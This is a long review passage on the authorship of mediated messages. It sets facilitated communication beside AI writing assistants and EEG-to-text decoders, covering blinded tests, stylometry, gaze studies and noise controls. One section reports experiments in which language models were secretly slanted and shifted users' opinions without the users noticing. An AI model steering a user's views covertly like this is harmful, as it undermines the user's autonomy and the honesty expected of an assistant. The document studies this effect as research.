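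ASHA supports letter boards where someone can verify authorship. It worries most about medical settings, where a spelled message might report pain, give consent or refuse treatment. It argues that the draft could put hospitals under pressure to accept a facilitator as they would a sign language interpreter. Unlike a facilitator, an interpreter works from signs that a second interpreter can see and check.

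The panel adopted its plan on 27 August, and *Washington weighs in on autism and employment discrimination* (Lord, 2026) puts its length at 330 pages. *Why Wouldn't You Try It?* (Strauss, 2026), an essay the Autistic Self Advocacy Network published in September, argues that not believing in spelling is more dangerous than believing in it. Disbelief takes away a speller's only voice if the speller really is the author, but belief does the same if the partner is the author, because everyone stops looking for what the speller is trying to communicate in other ways. Some of the Finnish pupils spat, kicked or pulled away while their facilitators typed for them.

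## Evidence from style, gaze and spontaneous remarks

Biklen and Schubert argued in 1991 that a controlled test damages the trust between the partners by implying that the disabled person is incompetent. They also expected autistic people to resist working with more than one facilitator, according to *Facilitated Communication and Children with Disabilities* (Simpson and Myles, 1995). Supporters of FC therefore looked in ordinary sessions for signs that the user was writing the messages, such as a spelling habit, a glance at the next letter or a remark about something the facilitator had not seen.

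The value of a trace depends on how well it separates the two possible authors:

P(trace | user is the author) ÷ P(trace | facilitator is the author)

Multiplying the odds that the user wrote the message by this ratio gives the new odds. Messages in Italian from an Italian user don't change the odds if the facilitator is also Italian, because either of them would have written in Italian and the ratio is therefore 1. Most of the dispute over indirect evidence is about the denominator, the probability that a facilitator would have produced the same evidence.

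### Biklen's six signs

Education Week (1992) printed a message that Bernard, a pupil at the Grafton School, typed to an interviewer: "EVERYOONE TSREATECD LIKE IVDJ DIDN'T NO MUCH CAUSE I DIDN'T TALK". The stray letters look like slips of an unsteady finger, and "no" for "know" looks like the spelling of someone who learned English by ear. Biklen and colleagues had treated features like these as signs of authenticity in their 1991 study. But when two people move one hand, a stray letter shows only that the finger missed, not who chose the word. Missing the "k" and "w" keys could also have turned "know" into "no".

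All six of Biklen's signs have an explanation in which the facilitator picks the words.

| Sign | How it could arise if the facilitator is the author | What would favour the user |
|---|---|---|
| Distinctive typing errors | Each pair of partners slips in its own way | The same errors when the user types alone |
| Phonetic spellings | Missed keys, or the facilitator's idea of how the user would spell | The same spellings in the user's unaided writing |
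| Unusual phrases | A stray letter leads to an odd word, or the facilitator expects an unusual mind | Phrases the user also speaks, unknown to the facilitator |
| Distinctive movements | A person's arm moves in its own way whoever steers it | Movements that reach the right letter when the facilitator does not know it |
| Different levels of independence | Some users need less guidance to follow a cue | Correct messages with no partner present |
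| Facts the facilitator was not thought to know | The facilitator overheard, inferred or guessed them | Facts that a tester picks and keeps from the facilitator |

Few users can produce the unaided writing needed to settle the first two rows. The Finnish girl who wrote about the teddy bear could write unaided, and her strangest spellings came from the joint typing.

Later researchers put more weight on unusual language as evidence of authorship. Saloviita (2018) reviewed their studies in *Does Linguistic Analysis Confirm the Validity of Facilitated Communication?* and found the reasoning circular. Researchers cannot learn what autistic writing looks like from facilitated texts and then use those features to prove that autistic people wrote the texts.

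The sixth sign would be strong evidence if anyone had counted the false statements as well as the true ones. Suppose a facilitator unknowingly makes 200 guesses a year about a user's life and gets 10% of them right. The family will remember the 20 correct guesses as revelations and dismiss the 180 wrong ones as jokes, bad moods or typing slips. Simpson and Myles describe a case in which wrong answers were noticed. A 29-year-old Australian woman had typed that her family abused her, and the government brought in two facilitators to check, one of whom did not know her. She failed to give her father's name or the family pet's name, and she misspelled her own name, though the rest of her spelling and grammar was sophisticated.

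### Two styles in one text

Stylometry, the statistical study of writing style, identifies authors by habits they hardly notice, such as how often they use common words. It seemed to offer FC researchers more objective evidence than a list of quirks. In *Individuals with developmental disabilities make their own stylistic contributions to text written*, Nicoli, Pavon and colleagues (2023) applied it to about 565,000 words typed with physical support at two Italian centres by 17 users, none of whom could write independently.

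For each text, the researchers counted the 1,000 most frequent words in the collection, then noted how far each count lay above or below average. They compared two such lists, a and b, with a standard formula:

distance = 1 − (a · b) ÷ (|a| |b|)

Two texts with the same pattern of over-used and under-used words have a distance of 0, unrelated patterns give 1, and opposite patterns give 2. The researchers repeated the comparison with three-character sequences instead of words.

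At each centre, their first study compared texts that several users had produced with the same facilitator. They divided each user's texts into two halves in three different ways. If the facilitator wrote everything in a single style, each half should resemble other users' texts as much as that user's other half. Each user's two halves grouped together in every analysis except one, in which a single user's halves grouped with other people's texts.

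The second study followed ten users across seven facilitators, with enough text from 28 user-facilitator pairs. The texts grouped mainly by facilitator. The same users even spelled "yes" differently depending on the facilitator, typing the correct *sì* with one and the informal *si* with another, though someone may have corrected the files later. The users also influenced the texts. The average distance was 0.89 for texts that shared only a user, 0.79 to 0.89 for texts that shared only a facilitator, and at least 1.04 for texts that shared neither.

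Two programs then classified how two texts were related, using only the distance between them and choosing among five categories. One was right 79% of the time and the other 65%. Neither figure measures how often a program named the correct author, and always choosing the largest category would have scored 58%. The 79% is probably too high, because 28 texts form only 378 pairs but the analysis used 756 distances, so each pair appears twice. A program that classifies a distance by looking up the nearest known ones will often find that distance's duplicate.

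A simpler count is more convincing. Each user's text with one facilitator was compared with a second facilitator's texts to find the one it most resembled. In 56 of 60 comparisons, the closest text was by the same user. Random ordering would have produced a match in fewer than half of them. Nicoli and colleagues concluded that user and facilitator had coauthored the texts.

### Could a facilitator write in ten styles?

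The results refute the idea that a facilitator writes in one style for everybody. But a facilitator who invented a voice for each user would also produce a distinct style for each. *Facilitated messages attributed to different people show distinctive styles*, a critical essay, points out that novelists do this for their characters, and suggests that facilitators unconsciously write as the person they imagine the user to be.

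Nicoli and colleagues thought this far-fetched. They argued that research on imitation deals with people who imitate deliberately, whereas sceptics say that facilitators influence the typing without knowing it. Nobody had shown that a person could keep as many as ten borrowed styles separate. Users who cannot write alone also give the facilitator nothing to copy. And a later facilitator who copied the style the first one invented would have to pick up the user's features and leave out her colleague's.

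These arguments have little force against the first study, where one facilitator could have developed each voice over years. The second study is harder to explain away, because several facilitators would have had to arrive at similar voices for the same person. But everyone who works with a woman who loves swimming and has painful legs knows both facts about her, and Nicoli and colleagues could not control for topic. Italian also marks gender, so a tired woman writes *stanca* and a tired man writes *stanco*. A facilitator typing for a woman would use the feminine endings, which would affect the counts of words and character sequences. Facilitators may also have read earlier sessions, which each centre kept in a folder under the user's name. A newcomer who borrowed the noticeable words and otherwise wrote as usual would produce the same mixture that the study found.

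A user could also influence the text without conveying any meaning. The critical essay suggests that a user sometimes hits an unexpected letter and the facilitator unconsciously completes an unusual word that fits it. A user who tends to hit the same part of the keyboard would give every facilitator the same stray letters, which would lead them to the same sorts of words.

Researchers could test this directly by asking the facilitators to write what each user might say, with the user out of the room. If those texts also grouped by user, the signatures would not be evidence of who had written the originals. Researchers could also pair the user with a new facilitator who knew nothing about the user and had read none of the files. If the user's signature still appeared, the invented-voice explanation would be hard to defend.

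Without either check, style alone is hardly better evidence of coauthorship than of an invented voice, and the blinded tests of FC make the facilitator the more likely author. Nicoli and colleagues acknowledge that stylometry cannot show whose thoughts a text expresses. Two of them belong to a charity that promotes FC and partly funded their studentships, though it had no say in the research.

### Looking before pointing

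Eye movements seem to provide evidence from closer to the moment when a letter is chosen. In *Hidden communicative competence*, Grayson, Emerson and colleagues (2012) tracked the gaze of one FC user and found that he looked longer at letters he was about to type and looked ahead to later letters in the word. Saloviita and colleagues point out that he had failed formal message-passing tasks and shown no ability to read or write alone.

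In *Eye-tracking reveals agency in assisted autistic communication*, Jaswal, Wayne and Golino (2020) studied nine nonspeaking autistic people who pointed to letters on a board without being touched. Staff at a training centre had picked them as skilled spellers, and each had at least two and a quarter years' practice. They wore glasses that recorded their gaze. An assistant read them a short lesson about the corpse flower or the Polynesian discovery of Hawaii, then asked questions and held up the board for them to answer.

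Within correctly spelled words, the participants' median time from one letter to the next was 0.95 seconds, and 94% of the letters they touched belonged in the word they were spelling. Every participant had at least one run of more than 20 correct letters. On average, they looked at 71% of the correct letters before touching them, with individuals ranging from 32% to 99%. They typically looked at the letter about half a second before touching it. Like non-autistic typists, they slowed down at the start of a word and sped up on common pairs of letters.

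Jaswal and colleagues argued that cueing could not work this well. For every letter, the assistant would have to signal one choice out of 26, and the speller would have to notice, decode and act on the signal. The researchers expected cueing to be slow and error-prone, with several glances at wrong letters before the right one. But 60% of the time, the correct letter was among the first two items participants looked at.

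Cueing would explain some of these measurements equally well. An assistant who spells the answer in her head will also pause between words and speed up on common letter pairs, and if the board moves in time with her spelling, the speller's eyes and finger would follow the same rhythm. Jaswal and colleagues used a simulation to show that participants looked at correct letters more often than chance would predict, but a speller who follows cues would do that too.

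Speed is the better argument, because an assistant who was cueing would have to get a signal across in about half a second. But Jaswal and colleagues compared the speed only with an expectation, not with timings of practised partners passing letters to each other by tilting a board. Also, not every letter requires a fresh choice among 26. A speller who has learned the word "sunflower" needs little or no signal after reaching the F. Such a speller would know how to spell, which would be worth discovering, but the assistant could still have chosen the word.

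Beals (2021) published a rebuttal of the study, *A recent eye-tracking study fails to reveal agency in assisted autistic communication*. *Critiques of Pro FC Articles*, a list compiled by opponents of these methods, makes two practical objections. The assistant held the board in the air instead of mounting it on a stand, so small movements might have guided both gaze and finger. She also knew the material, and more than half of the questions in each lesson asked for the spelling of a given word or for a fact she had just read aloud.

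Jaswal and colleagues accept that the assistant had some influence. She sometimes redirected a participant or said a word before the participant had finished spelling it, and they regard this as a normal part of conversation. They avoided blinded tests because, they argue, speaking children practise for years telling adults things the adults don't know, while letter-board training uses content the assistant already knows. The Jaswal Lab describes the result as an "existence proof" that some people can convey their own thoughts this way, and says all the participants were working towards spelling without anyone holding the board.

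The lack of practice might explain a failure to pass on new information. Even so, the researchers could have put the board on a stand, or had a second person ask the open questions while the assistant was out of earshot. Either change would have kept the eye tracker and made the two explanations predict different results.

A later experiment used a virtual display instead of a board held by an assistant. According to *Can the HoloGaze liberate S2Ced individuals from their facilitators?*, a critic's account, Nazari and colleagues (2024) had nonspeaking autistic people spell dictated words by looking at letters in the display. Six of the 12 who attempted the spelling completed both stages. In the second stage, where the letters no longer flashed as a guide, about 39% of their choices were wrong and a correct letter took nearly six seconds. That is much slower than one letter a second, but the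 equipment was new to them and the participants may not have been comparable. Individual error rates ranged from 8% to 63%, so at least one person spelled short words well.

Critics can make the opposite mistake. *Deconstructing an interview with Vikram Jaswal* responds to reports of people who now type independently by saying that cues may become too subtle for an observer to detect. No video can count for or against cues that an observer can't detect. The way to test for them is to change what the assistant knows.

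### When the mediator has samples

Nicoli and colleagues doubted that a facilitator could keep ten styles apart, imitate without meaning to, or copy someone who had never written alone. These doubts don't apply to a language model, which can write for any number of people and often has years of a person's own writing to work from, as Gmail's Suggested Replies does.

A match in style is weaker evidence that a person wrote a text if the alternative author is a model with samples of her writing. Suppose a program accepts a text as Anna's 90% of the time when she wrote it and 5% of the time when a stranger did. A match then multiplies the odds that she wrote it by 18. If the alternative author is a model that has read her emails, and the program accepts its texts 80% of the time, a match multiplies the odds by only about 1.1. Typing errors and favourite phrases also become weaker evidence, because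 a model can copy them.

A text can also carry one person's meaning in another person's style. Nicoli and colleagues mention Hildegard of Bingen, the medieval abbess who dictated her works. Software can detect the style of the editor who adjusted her sentences, though the thoughts were hers. Similarly, when someone gives a model a complete argument in rough notes, the result may keep her point but lose her style. If she asks it only to decline an invitation, the reply may sound just like her but give a reason she never had. Giving the model a full sample of her writing on the subject does not guarantee that it will convey what she means. In Röttger and colleagues' experiment, the model shifted readers' impressions even when it had the participant's own paragraph.

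Gaze helps little here. A user who looks at a suggested sentence has probably read it, but she has to read it whether she means to accept or reject it.

Facts are more promising evidence. A correct flight time in a reply doesn't show that the user supplied it if the model could search the user's mailbox. But a company can record every document and instruction that a model receives, whereas nobody can list everything a facilitator has overheard. If a message contains a detail that appears nowhere in the model's other material and that the model could not have guessed, the detail must have come from the user. A tester can therefore check for Biklen's sixth sign, which was only an anecdote in FC.

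## What mediators and principals report about authorship

When asked who wrote a message, facilitators nearly always say that the disabled person did, and people who write with AI assistants tend to say that they stayed in control. Most of them are probably sincere. To check whether they are also right, psychologists have set up sessions in which the researchers knew where the content came from and the participants did not.

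### Facilitators who supplied the answers

In *Facilitated Communication as an Ideomotor Response*, Burgess, Kirsch and colleagues (1998) used a commercial training video to teach facilitated communication to 40 college students. Each student then facilitated for a woman who was working with the researchers, but whom they introduced as developmentally disabled and unable to speak. The students had received information that was mostly unknown to her, and 89% produced responses that matched it. All 40 gave her at least part of the credit for the communication, and most gave her all of it.

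The confederate knew some of the information, so she might have contributed something. Wegner, Fuller and Sparrow (2003), in *Clever Hands*, ruled this out in three experiments by not giving the confederate the questions. In the basic version, a student rested two fingers on keys marked "yes" and "no", and the confederate laid two fingers on top. The experimenter told the confederate to think of each answer without pressing. The student was supposed to sense which key the confederate wanted and press it, without trying to answer. Both wore headphones, but only the student's played the questions. Some were easy ("Are there 15 months in a year?") and some were hard ("Is the capital of Delaware Wilmington?").

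In two earlier experiments, participants sat alone and tried to answer yes/no questions at random, which should have made half their answers correct.

| Task | Easy questions right | Hard questions right | Influence credited to the partner (actual: none) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at random | 82% | 54% | no partner |
| Answer at random, some with a $50 prize for randomness | 65% | 54% | no partner |
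| Sense the partner's finger movements | 87% | 60% | 36% |
| The same, after a video for or against FC | 82% | 51% | 41% after the favourable video, 24% after the critical one |
| Sense the partner's answers with or without touch | 92% with touch, 94% without | 55% | 43% with touch, 32% without |

The prize made people worse at estimating how many answers they had got right, but it did not make their answers more random. Those competing for it guessed 52%, when the true figure was 64%. Those not competing for it guessed 57%, when the true figure was 60%. This matters for FC because trainers tell facilitators not to influence the typing. A facilitator who tries hard to hold back may become more confident that she has succeeded without influencing the message any less.

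How much influence students credited to their partners depended on whether they believed in FC, not on how many of the easy questions they got right. Those who had watched the favourable video were also more inclined to agree that they had felt a pulse in the partner's finger just before responding. A facilitator's confidence is therefore better evidence of her belief in the method than of who produced the words.

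The correct answers are weaker evidence than they seem. A student guessing how another student would answer a question about the number of months in a year has good reason to get it right, and students who assumed that their partner knew the easy answers did get more of them right. "Influence" is also ambiguous, since someone who pressed "no" because she expected her partner to know the answer might honestly give the partner some credit. This objection applies less to Burgess and colleagues' experiment, because their students passed on particular information that the confederate mostly lacked, and still named the confederate as its source.

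All these facilitators were beginners, and experienced ones might be better at noticing their own influence. But in the blinded tests of real FC pairs, experienced facilitators repeatedly produced answers that only they could have known.

### How someone could write without noticing

Burgess and colleagues explained their result as an *ideomotor response*, a movement that people make when they think of it, without deciding to move. The physiologist William Carpenter coined the term in 1852. For example, people who hold a weight on a string and imagine it swinging often set it swinging. The students who responded most strongly to a similar pendulum task also tended to produce more in the FC session. A facilitator who thinks of the letter A might likewise nudge a hand towards the left of the keyboard.

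In a 1997 study, Emiko Kezuka measured such nudges. According to *How Effectively does the Ideomotor Response Explain Cueing in Facilitated Communication?*, an essay on a site critical of FC, Kezuka linked the facilitator's and client's fingers with rods or ribbons and recorded the pressure between them. The facilitator tensed when the client's finger moved away from the right letter and relaxed when it hovered over it. With practice, the client learned to press when the tension eased.

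Wegner and colleagues object that ideomotor movements are small and seldom account for long actions with many stages, such as typing a paragraph. But Kezuka's measurements suggest that a small movement is enough to choose a letter, because the client's own arm does most of the moving and the facilitator only has to indicate where to stop. A long message would then need many small signals rather than a large one. Composing the message is harder to explain, since somebody has to plan each sentence before anyone can spell it.

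Wegner and colleagues argue that the facilitator plans the message in the ordinary way and then misjudges who planned it. They propose that people have no direct knowledge of having caused an action and infer it from clues, such as whether they had the thought beforehand and whether anyone else could have been responsible. In facilitated communication there is always another possible author, whose hand is on the keyboard and whom the facilitator believes to be literate. In their experiments, answering correctly was unrelated to how much credit participants gave their partner. This fits the account because it suggests that producing an answer and deciding whose it was are separate processes. However, the experiments used only yes/no questions, so nobody composed a sentence and then credited it to a partner.

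Some facilitators' accounts suggest that a long message could grow out of many small decisions. These facilitators say they type the first letters of a word to get the person started, or finish a phrase once they think they know what the person means. Each of these steps can feel like help, even if together they produce the whole sentence. Facilitators also have to support the person's arm, pull it back after each letter, keep a rhythm and steer away from obvious mistakes, which leaves little attention for what their own hand is doing.

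Some messages may be strings of letters that nobody composed and that someone finds a meaning in afterwards. The second part of *How Effectively does the Ideomotor Response Explain Cueing in Facilitated Communication?* describes a scene from a 1993 television documentary in which a mother recalls the moment that convinced her. Her daughter laughed whenever her father wiggled his nose. One day, when he was out, the daughter pointed to the letters I-M-S-N-O-S, and the mother read this as "I miss nose". Finding a meaning afterwards could account for short, cryptic messages, but hardly for fluent essays.

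### Writing with a slanted assistant

Someone using an AI writing assistant seems better placed to judge, because she sees each suggestion appear, knows it came from software, and can refuse it. To test how far this protects her, researchers have secretly given the assistant an opinion.

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others got suggestions from GPT-3, an early large language model, which had been secretly instructed to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. Judges rated the posts sentence by sentence and found that people with an assistant were about twice as likely to argue its side as those who wrote alone. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social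 media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The critical assistant moved answers about as far the other way. Both shifts were small, around a fifth of a standard deviation.

Few participants noticed that the assistant's suggestions were unbalanced. Only 10% said so when the assistant agreed with them, and only 30% when it disagreed. Between a fifth and a third thought it had inspired or changed their argument.

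Jakesch and colleagues did not ask for opinions before the task, because people who have just stated a view may feel bound to defend it. Instead, they asked at the end what participants had thought beforehand. The assistant affected even these recollections, by 14% of a standard deviation. The comparison between groups is still sound because participants were randomly assigned, but the study cannot show which individuals changed their minds. The effect on recollections also suggests that a tester can't establish what a writer used to think by asking her afterward.

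A larger study, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci and Mor Naaman of Cornell Tech, appeared in *Science Advances* in March 2026. It had more than 2,500 participants and covered political questions including standardised testing, the death penalty and voting by felons (Science News, *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*). Scientific American reports that people who saw the AI's biased suggestions shifted towards its positions, and that they tended not to notice the bias or the change in their own thinking. The researchers warned some participants before they wrote and others afterwards, but Naaman said neither warning helped.

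According to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, biased AI suggestions changed people's opinions more than reading ready-made arguments did. If so, new information can't be the whole explanation. The researchers think people are in effect writing the biased view themselves, and earlier psychological research has found that this can change what a person believes.

*Reactive Writers* examines how this happens through interviews with 19 people who had just written with a slanted assistant. The interviewers played back each session, pausing it to ask what the writer had been thinking. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but took up the assistant's points about fake news and harassment because "they weren't wrong". Another denied being influenced, pointing out that they had rejected some suggestions. Two found the first few suggestions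 sensible and then began accepting others without reading them to the end. A writer who disliked the assistant's cheerful view argued against it, and so wrote about the topics the assistant had raised.

These writers could reject any suggestion but could not choose which ones appeared. The researchers also analysed 1,291 sessions from Jakesch and colleagues' 2023 experiment. The more suggestions people saw on a topic, the more they wrote about it, even after accounting for text they had accepted directly. The median writer with an assistant took 28 of 112 words from it. A record of who typed what would show that this person wrote three quarters of the essay, but would not show the assistant's effect on its subject. Because the analysis reuses sessions from the earlier experiment, it helps explain that result but does not replicate it.

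### Feeling like the author

Researchers also ask people directly whether an AI-assisted text is theirs. Many use the idea of psychological ownership, which *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) describes as the feeling that something is "mine", regardless of who legally owns it.

In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (2023), Draxler and colleagues found that people declare themselves authors of AI-written text they don't feel they own. In the first experiment, 30 people each produced four postcards from an imaginary trip to New York. They wrote one themselves, edited up to 30 words of an AI draft for another, chose among three AI drafts for a third, and were given an AI draft as the fourth. They then posted each card on a website with a blank field for the author's name.

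*Vibe Interventions* (2026) reports that people felt more ownership of a text when they had more influence over it, but not when the model was tuned to their own writing. So a text may sound like someone without feeling like her own. *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* (2025) notes that people were also more willing to claim authorship of a text when an AI had helped with it than when another person had. Politeness may be part of the reason, since only a human helper would be slighted by going uncredited.

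The feeling of ownership is an unreliable guide to who chose the content. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) cites an experiment in which the extra effort of working AI suggestions into the text by hand made people feel more ownership of them than when the software inserted them.

People also mean different things by ownership. *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* describes research finding that academic writers care most about the ideas and creative writers about the form and language. If an AI polishes the sentences in a scholar's article and a novelist's chapter, the scholar may feel that the work is still entirely hers, while the novelist may feel that the most important part has been lost. The kind of text also matters. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) cites a finding that people feel less ownership of AI-generated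 poems than of emails. A tester would learn more by asking separately who thought of the point, who chose the words and who decided to send the message.

Even precise questions depend on memory. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) had 184 people think of solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the ocean and write a sentence about each solution. They did each step sometimes alone and sometimes with a chatbot. About a week later, they looked at 40 of their own sentences mixed with 20 they had never seen, and said where each idea and each sentence had come from.

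Participants were least accurate about authorship when they had used the chatbot for only one step, either the idea or the sentence. If the chatbot had helped with the idea and the person had written the sentence alone, the odds of correctly naming the idea's source were 95% lower than when the person had done both. For example, someone who is right 95% of the time about ideas she both had and wrote up herself has odds of 19 to 1. Cutting those odds by 95% leaves 0.95 to 1, so she would be right a little less than half the time. Participants also overestimated their accuracy, by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences.

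People often mix their own work with a chatbot's, either by writing up its idea or by having it write up theirs. A statement they make about authorship weeks later, for a journal or a court, may therefore be honest but wrong. A saved record of the prompts and drafts would be better evidence.

### How much approval can show

A principal's *endorsement*, her approval of a message after seeing it, is still useful because people do catch statements that are plainly false about themselves. One writer in *Reactive Writers* rejected a suggestion because "that was not the thing I experienced". Röttger and colleagues' participants firmly preferred their own paragraph to the AI's in 16% of cases, even though they could edit the AI's first.

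A writer's approval of a draft is stronger evidence against some errors than others. Suppose she approves 95% of drafts that express her view, 5% of drafts that reverse it and 80% of drafts that exaggerate it. Her approval then raises the odds that a draft is faithful rather than reversed by a factor of 19, but raises the odds that it is faithful rather than exaggerated by a factor of only about 1.2. Rejection is often more informative, though a writer may reject a faithful draft because she dislikes its style.

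Approval is even weaker evidence that a message says what the person means when correcting it takes a long time. Someone who spells five words a minute needs four minutes to replace a 20-word sentence but only a moment to accept it, so she will reasonably accept errors that don't matter enough to her to spend four minutes fixing. A veto button on a speech implant doesn't solve this problem, because it lets her block a bad sentence but doesn't give her a better one.

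No experiment described here directly varied how much effort correction took. The nearest evidence comes from Jakesch and colleagues, who compared people who finished their posts in under 160 seconds with people who took four to six minutes. Both groups' posts shifted towards the assistant's view, by 0.38 for the quick writers and 0.20 for the slower ones, on a scale from −1 (social media is bad) to 1 (it is good). But the writers were not assigned to be quick or slow, and the quick ones may have cared less.

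The person also has to convey her approval to the tester by a route the mediator doesn't control, so a facilitated "yes, those are my words" doesn't count. A nod or a choice between two cards, made with the facilitator out of the room, would be better evidence, provided she has independently shown that she understands the question.

A mediator that learns from approval may become less faithful. Röttger and colleagues tried to stop AI drafts from making writers seem politically extreme. Telling the model to preserve the writer's position did not reliably help. They then trained two models to predict how readers would perceive a writer's position, generated several drafts, and chose the one predicted to distort it least. This cut the exaggeration from 7.4 to 3.4 points on a 100-point scale. But writers then preferred the AI draft to their own text in only 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%.

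Users accepted the more faithful drafts less often, probably because those drafts also made them seem less clear, confident and knowledgeable. Even so, a company that chose drafts by acceptance rate would have picked the version that misrepresented users' politics more.

AI assistance may alter messages most for the people who most need help. In the main study, it raised perceived confidence by 18.3 points for writers whose own paragraphs seemed among the least confident, but by only 2.6 points for those who already seemed confident. If unconfident writers also find it harder to improve on a fluent draft, their approval is the weakest evidence that the draft says what they mean.

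### When adopting a suggestion is a real choice

Someone can accept all this evidence and still think the message belongs to the person who approved it. A politician can mean a speech that someone else drafted. People also get ideas from friends, books and colleagues, and holding them to their first thought would deny them the chance to find a better one. One writer in *Reactive Writers* was glad to be prompted about misinformation and hate speech, which they would not have thought of on their own. Another saw that the text had moved away from its original neutral position and "was fine with it".

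Maslen and Rainey's account of ownership supports this reply, but only when the person knows that the device influenced the message. Most people in the slanted-assistant experiments did not know. The warnings only partly met this requirement because they described what the AI tends to do in general. A writer who hears that AI often makes opinions more extreme still has to work out whether it has done so in her draft. Showing her the opinion she recorded at the start beside the one readers infer from the draft would give her something specific to accept or reject.

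Even informed approval of a message shows only that the person is willing to say it, not that they chose its content, and most people are willing to say a wide range of things. Jakesch and colleagues assigned the assistants at random, so some participants who argued that social media is harmful would probably have argued the opposite with the other assistant and been equally comfortable with the result. Any acceptable message will do for declining an invitation, but a legislator who reads letters from voters, or a doctor who asks a patient whether she wants an operation, needs to know whether the answer would have been different with a different assistant.

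## Feeding a decoder noise instead of brain signals

Someone who depends on a brain decoder may have no other way to approve or reject its messages, but researchers can test the decoder without asking her. They replace the brain recording with random numbers, leave the rest of the system unchanged, and see whether the output gets worse. If this *noise control* scores as well as the real recording, then even fluent output with a high score isn't evidence that the decoder used the brain signal.

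Noise controls have cast the most doubt on decoders that use electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. EEG requires no surgery, but its signals are weaker and more blurred than those from implants, so an EEG decoder relies heavily on its language model.

### From scalp recordings to sentences

Much of this research uses ZuCo, a public collection of recordings from 30 people who read film reviews and Wikipedia sentences while wearing an EEG cap. An eye tracker recorded when they looked at each word, so researchers can match a stretch of EEG to each word. Wang and Ji built an influential decoder on this data in 2022. As Jo, Yang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?*, it works in three steps:

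1. Software measures the EEG in eight frequency bands while the reader looks at a word, which gives 840 numbers.
2. An encoder, a neural network that learns from the ZuCo recordings, converts these numbers into a vector like those a language model uses internally to represent words.
3. BART, a language model that has already learned English from a large body of text, takes the vectors for the whole sentence and writes it out one word or word fragment at a time.

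Training adjusts the system to make the correct sentence more probable. The encoder can contribute by learning to extract words from EEG, which is hard, and BART by learning what ZuCo sentences are usually like, which is easy and requires no brain data.

### How teacher forcing gives away the answer

A text generator chooses each word in the light of the words before it. In normal use, those are words it has written itself. With *teacher forcing*, it gets the correct earlier words instead:

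Normal use: P(next word | brain signal, words the model has written)

Teacher forcing: P(next word | brain signal, correct words so far)

Developers train most text generators by giving them the correct preceding words at each step, because otherwise an early mistake would spoil the rest of the sentence. In a test, however, this gives the model part of the answer, which it would not have in real use because a person who could supply those words would not need the decoder.

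Jo and colleagues give an example from a film review: "It's not a particularly good film, but neither is it a monsterous one." In the table, the decoder's output lines up with the original if we assume BART split the misspelt "monsterous" into two fragments.

| Correct text supplied so far | Next in the original | Decoder's choice |
|---|---|---|
| It | 's | 's |
| It's | not | a |
| It's not | a | a |
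| … not a | particularly | bad |
| … a particularly | good | good |
| … particularly good | film | movie |
| … good film | , | , |
| … film, | but | but |
| … film, but | neither | it |
| … but neither | is | is |
| … neither is | it | it |
| … is it | a | bad |
| … it a | monsterous | bad . |
| … a monsterous | one | one |
| … monsterous one | . | . |

Anyone who knows English could guess most of the words the decoder got right. "Good" is an obvious guess after "It's not a particularly", and so is "is" after "but neither". The decoder failed on words that were harder to predict, such as "particularly" and "monsterous". A second copy of BART, trained and tested on random numbers, produced exactly the same output.

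Without teacher forcing, the decoder turned the same review into "He was elected to the United States House of Representatives in 1946." The copy fed noise instead of brain signals produced text about a man "educated at the University of Virginia". Both had produced a stock opening from Wikipedia biographies.

Researchers usually score such output with BLEU, a measure from machine translation that counts the words and phrases it shares with the correct sentence:

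BLEU-N = B × (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

Here p₁ is the share of single words in the output that also appear in the correct sentence, p₂ is the same share for two-word sequences, and so on. Each word or sequence counts at most as many times as it appears in the correct sentence. B lowers the score of output that is too short. It is 1 if the output is at least as long as the correct sentence and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise, where r and c are the lengths of the correct sentence and the output. Papers usually multiply the result by 100.

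BLEU-1 therefore mostly measures how many words match, in any order. If punctuation marks count as words and capitals don't matter, the teacher-forced output above matches 11 of 16 words and scores 69. The sentence about the congressman shares only its full stop with the review and scores 6.

### Four combinations of EEG and noise

Jo and colleagues trained three language models, BART, Pegasus and T5, on either EEG or noise, then tested each trained model on either. They kept the test sentences out of training. The table gives BLEU-1 scores for BART and T5.

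| Trained on | Tested on | BART, teacher forcing | BART, without | T5, teacher forcing | T5, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | EEG | 39.3 | 13.7 | 43.5 | 16.6 |
| EEG | Noise | 39.3 | 13.9 | 43.5 | 15.4 |
| Noise | EEG | 39.7 | 14.1 | 43.5 | 16.0 |
| Noise | Noise | 39.7 | 14.2 | 43.6 | 15.5 |

The BART model that never received brain data scored slightly higher than the one trained and tested on EEG, with or without teacher forcing. A model trained on EEG also scored no lower when tested on noise, so its score did not depend on the recording. Teacher forcing nearly tripled BART's scores, which is why earlier results had looked fairly good.

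Without it, BART's word error rate was between 108% and 111% in all four combinations. This rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct sentence. The decoder did worse than if it had produced no text, which would have given a rate of 100%.

Only T5's results hint that EEG helped. Without teacher forcing, T5 scored 1.1 points higher when trained and tested on EEG than when trained and tested on noise. In a second mix of ZuCo recordings, the gap was 0.5 points. But the T5 model trained on noise, which could not have learned to read EEG, also scored 0.4 points higher when tested on EEG than on noise. In the second mix, it scored 0.4 points lower. Differences of about half a point evidently arise for reasons unrelated to decoding, and one score per combination isn't enough to show that the 1.1-point gap means more.

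These results also cast doubt on the field's apparent progress. Yang and colleagues list teacher-forced BLEU-1 scores on ZuCo that rise from 40.1 for Wang and Ji's decoder in 2022 to 45.2 for EEG2Text in 2024. In Jo and colleagues' second mix, T5 scored 45.8 on pure noise. The systems trained on different data, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but changing the language model alone can evidently produce a gain of that size.

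Jo and colleagues showed that these models did not use the EEG in any way that improved their scores. EEG might still contain information about language that a better model or better recordings would reveal.

### COFETT and its repeated noise scores

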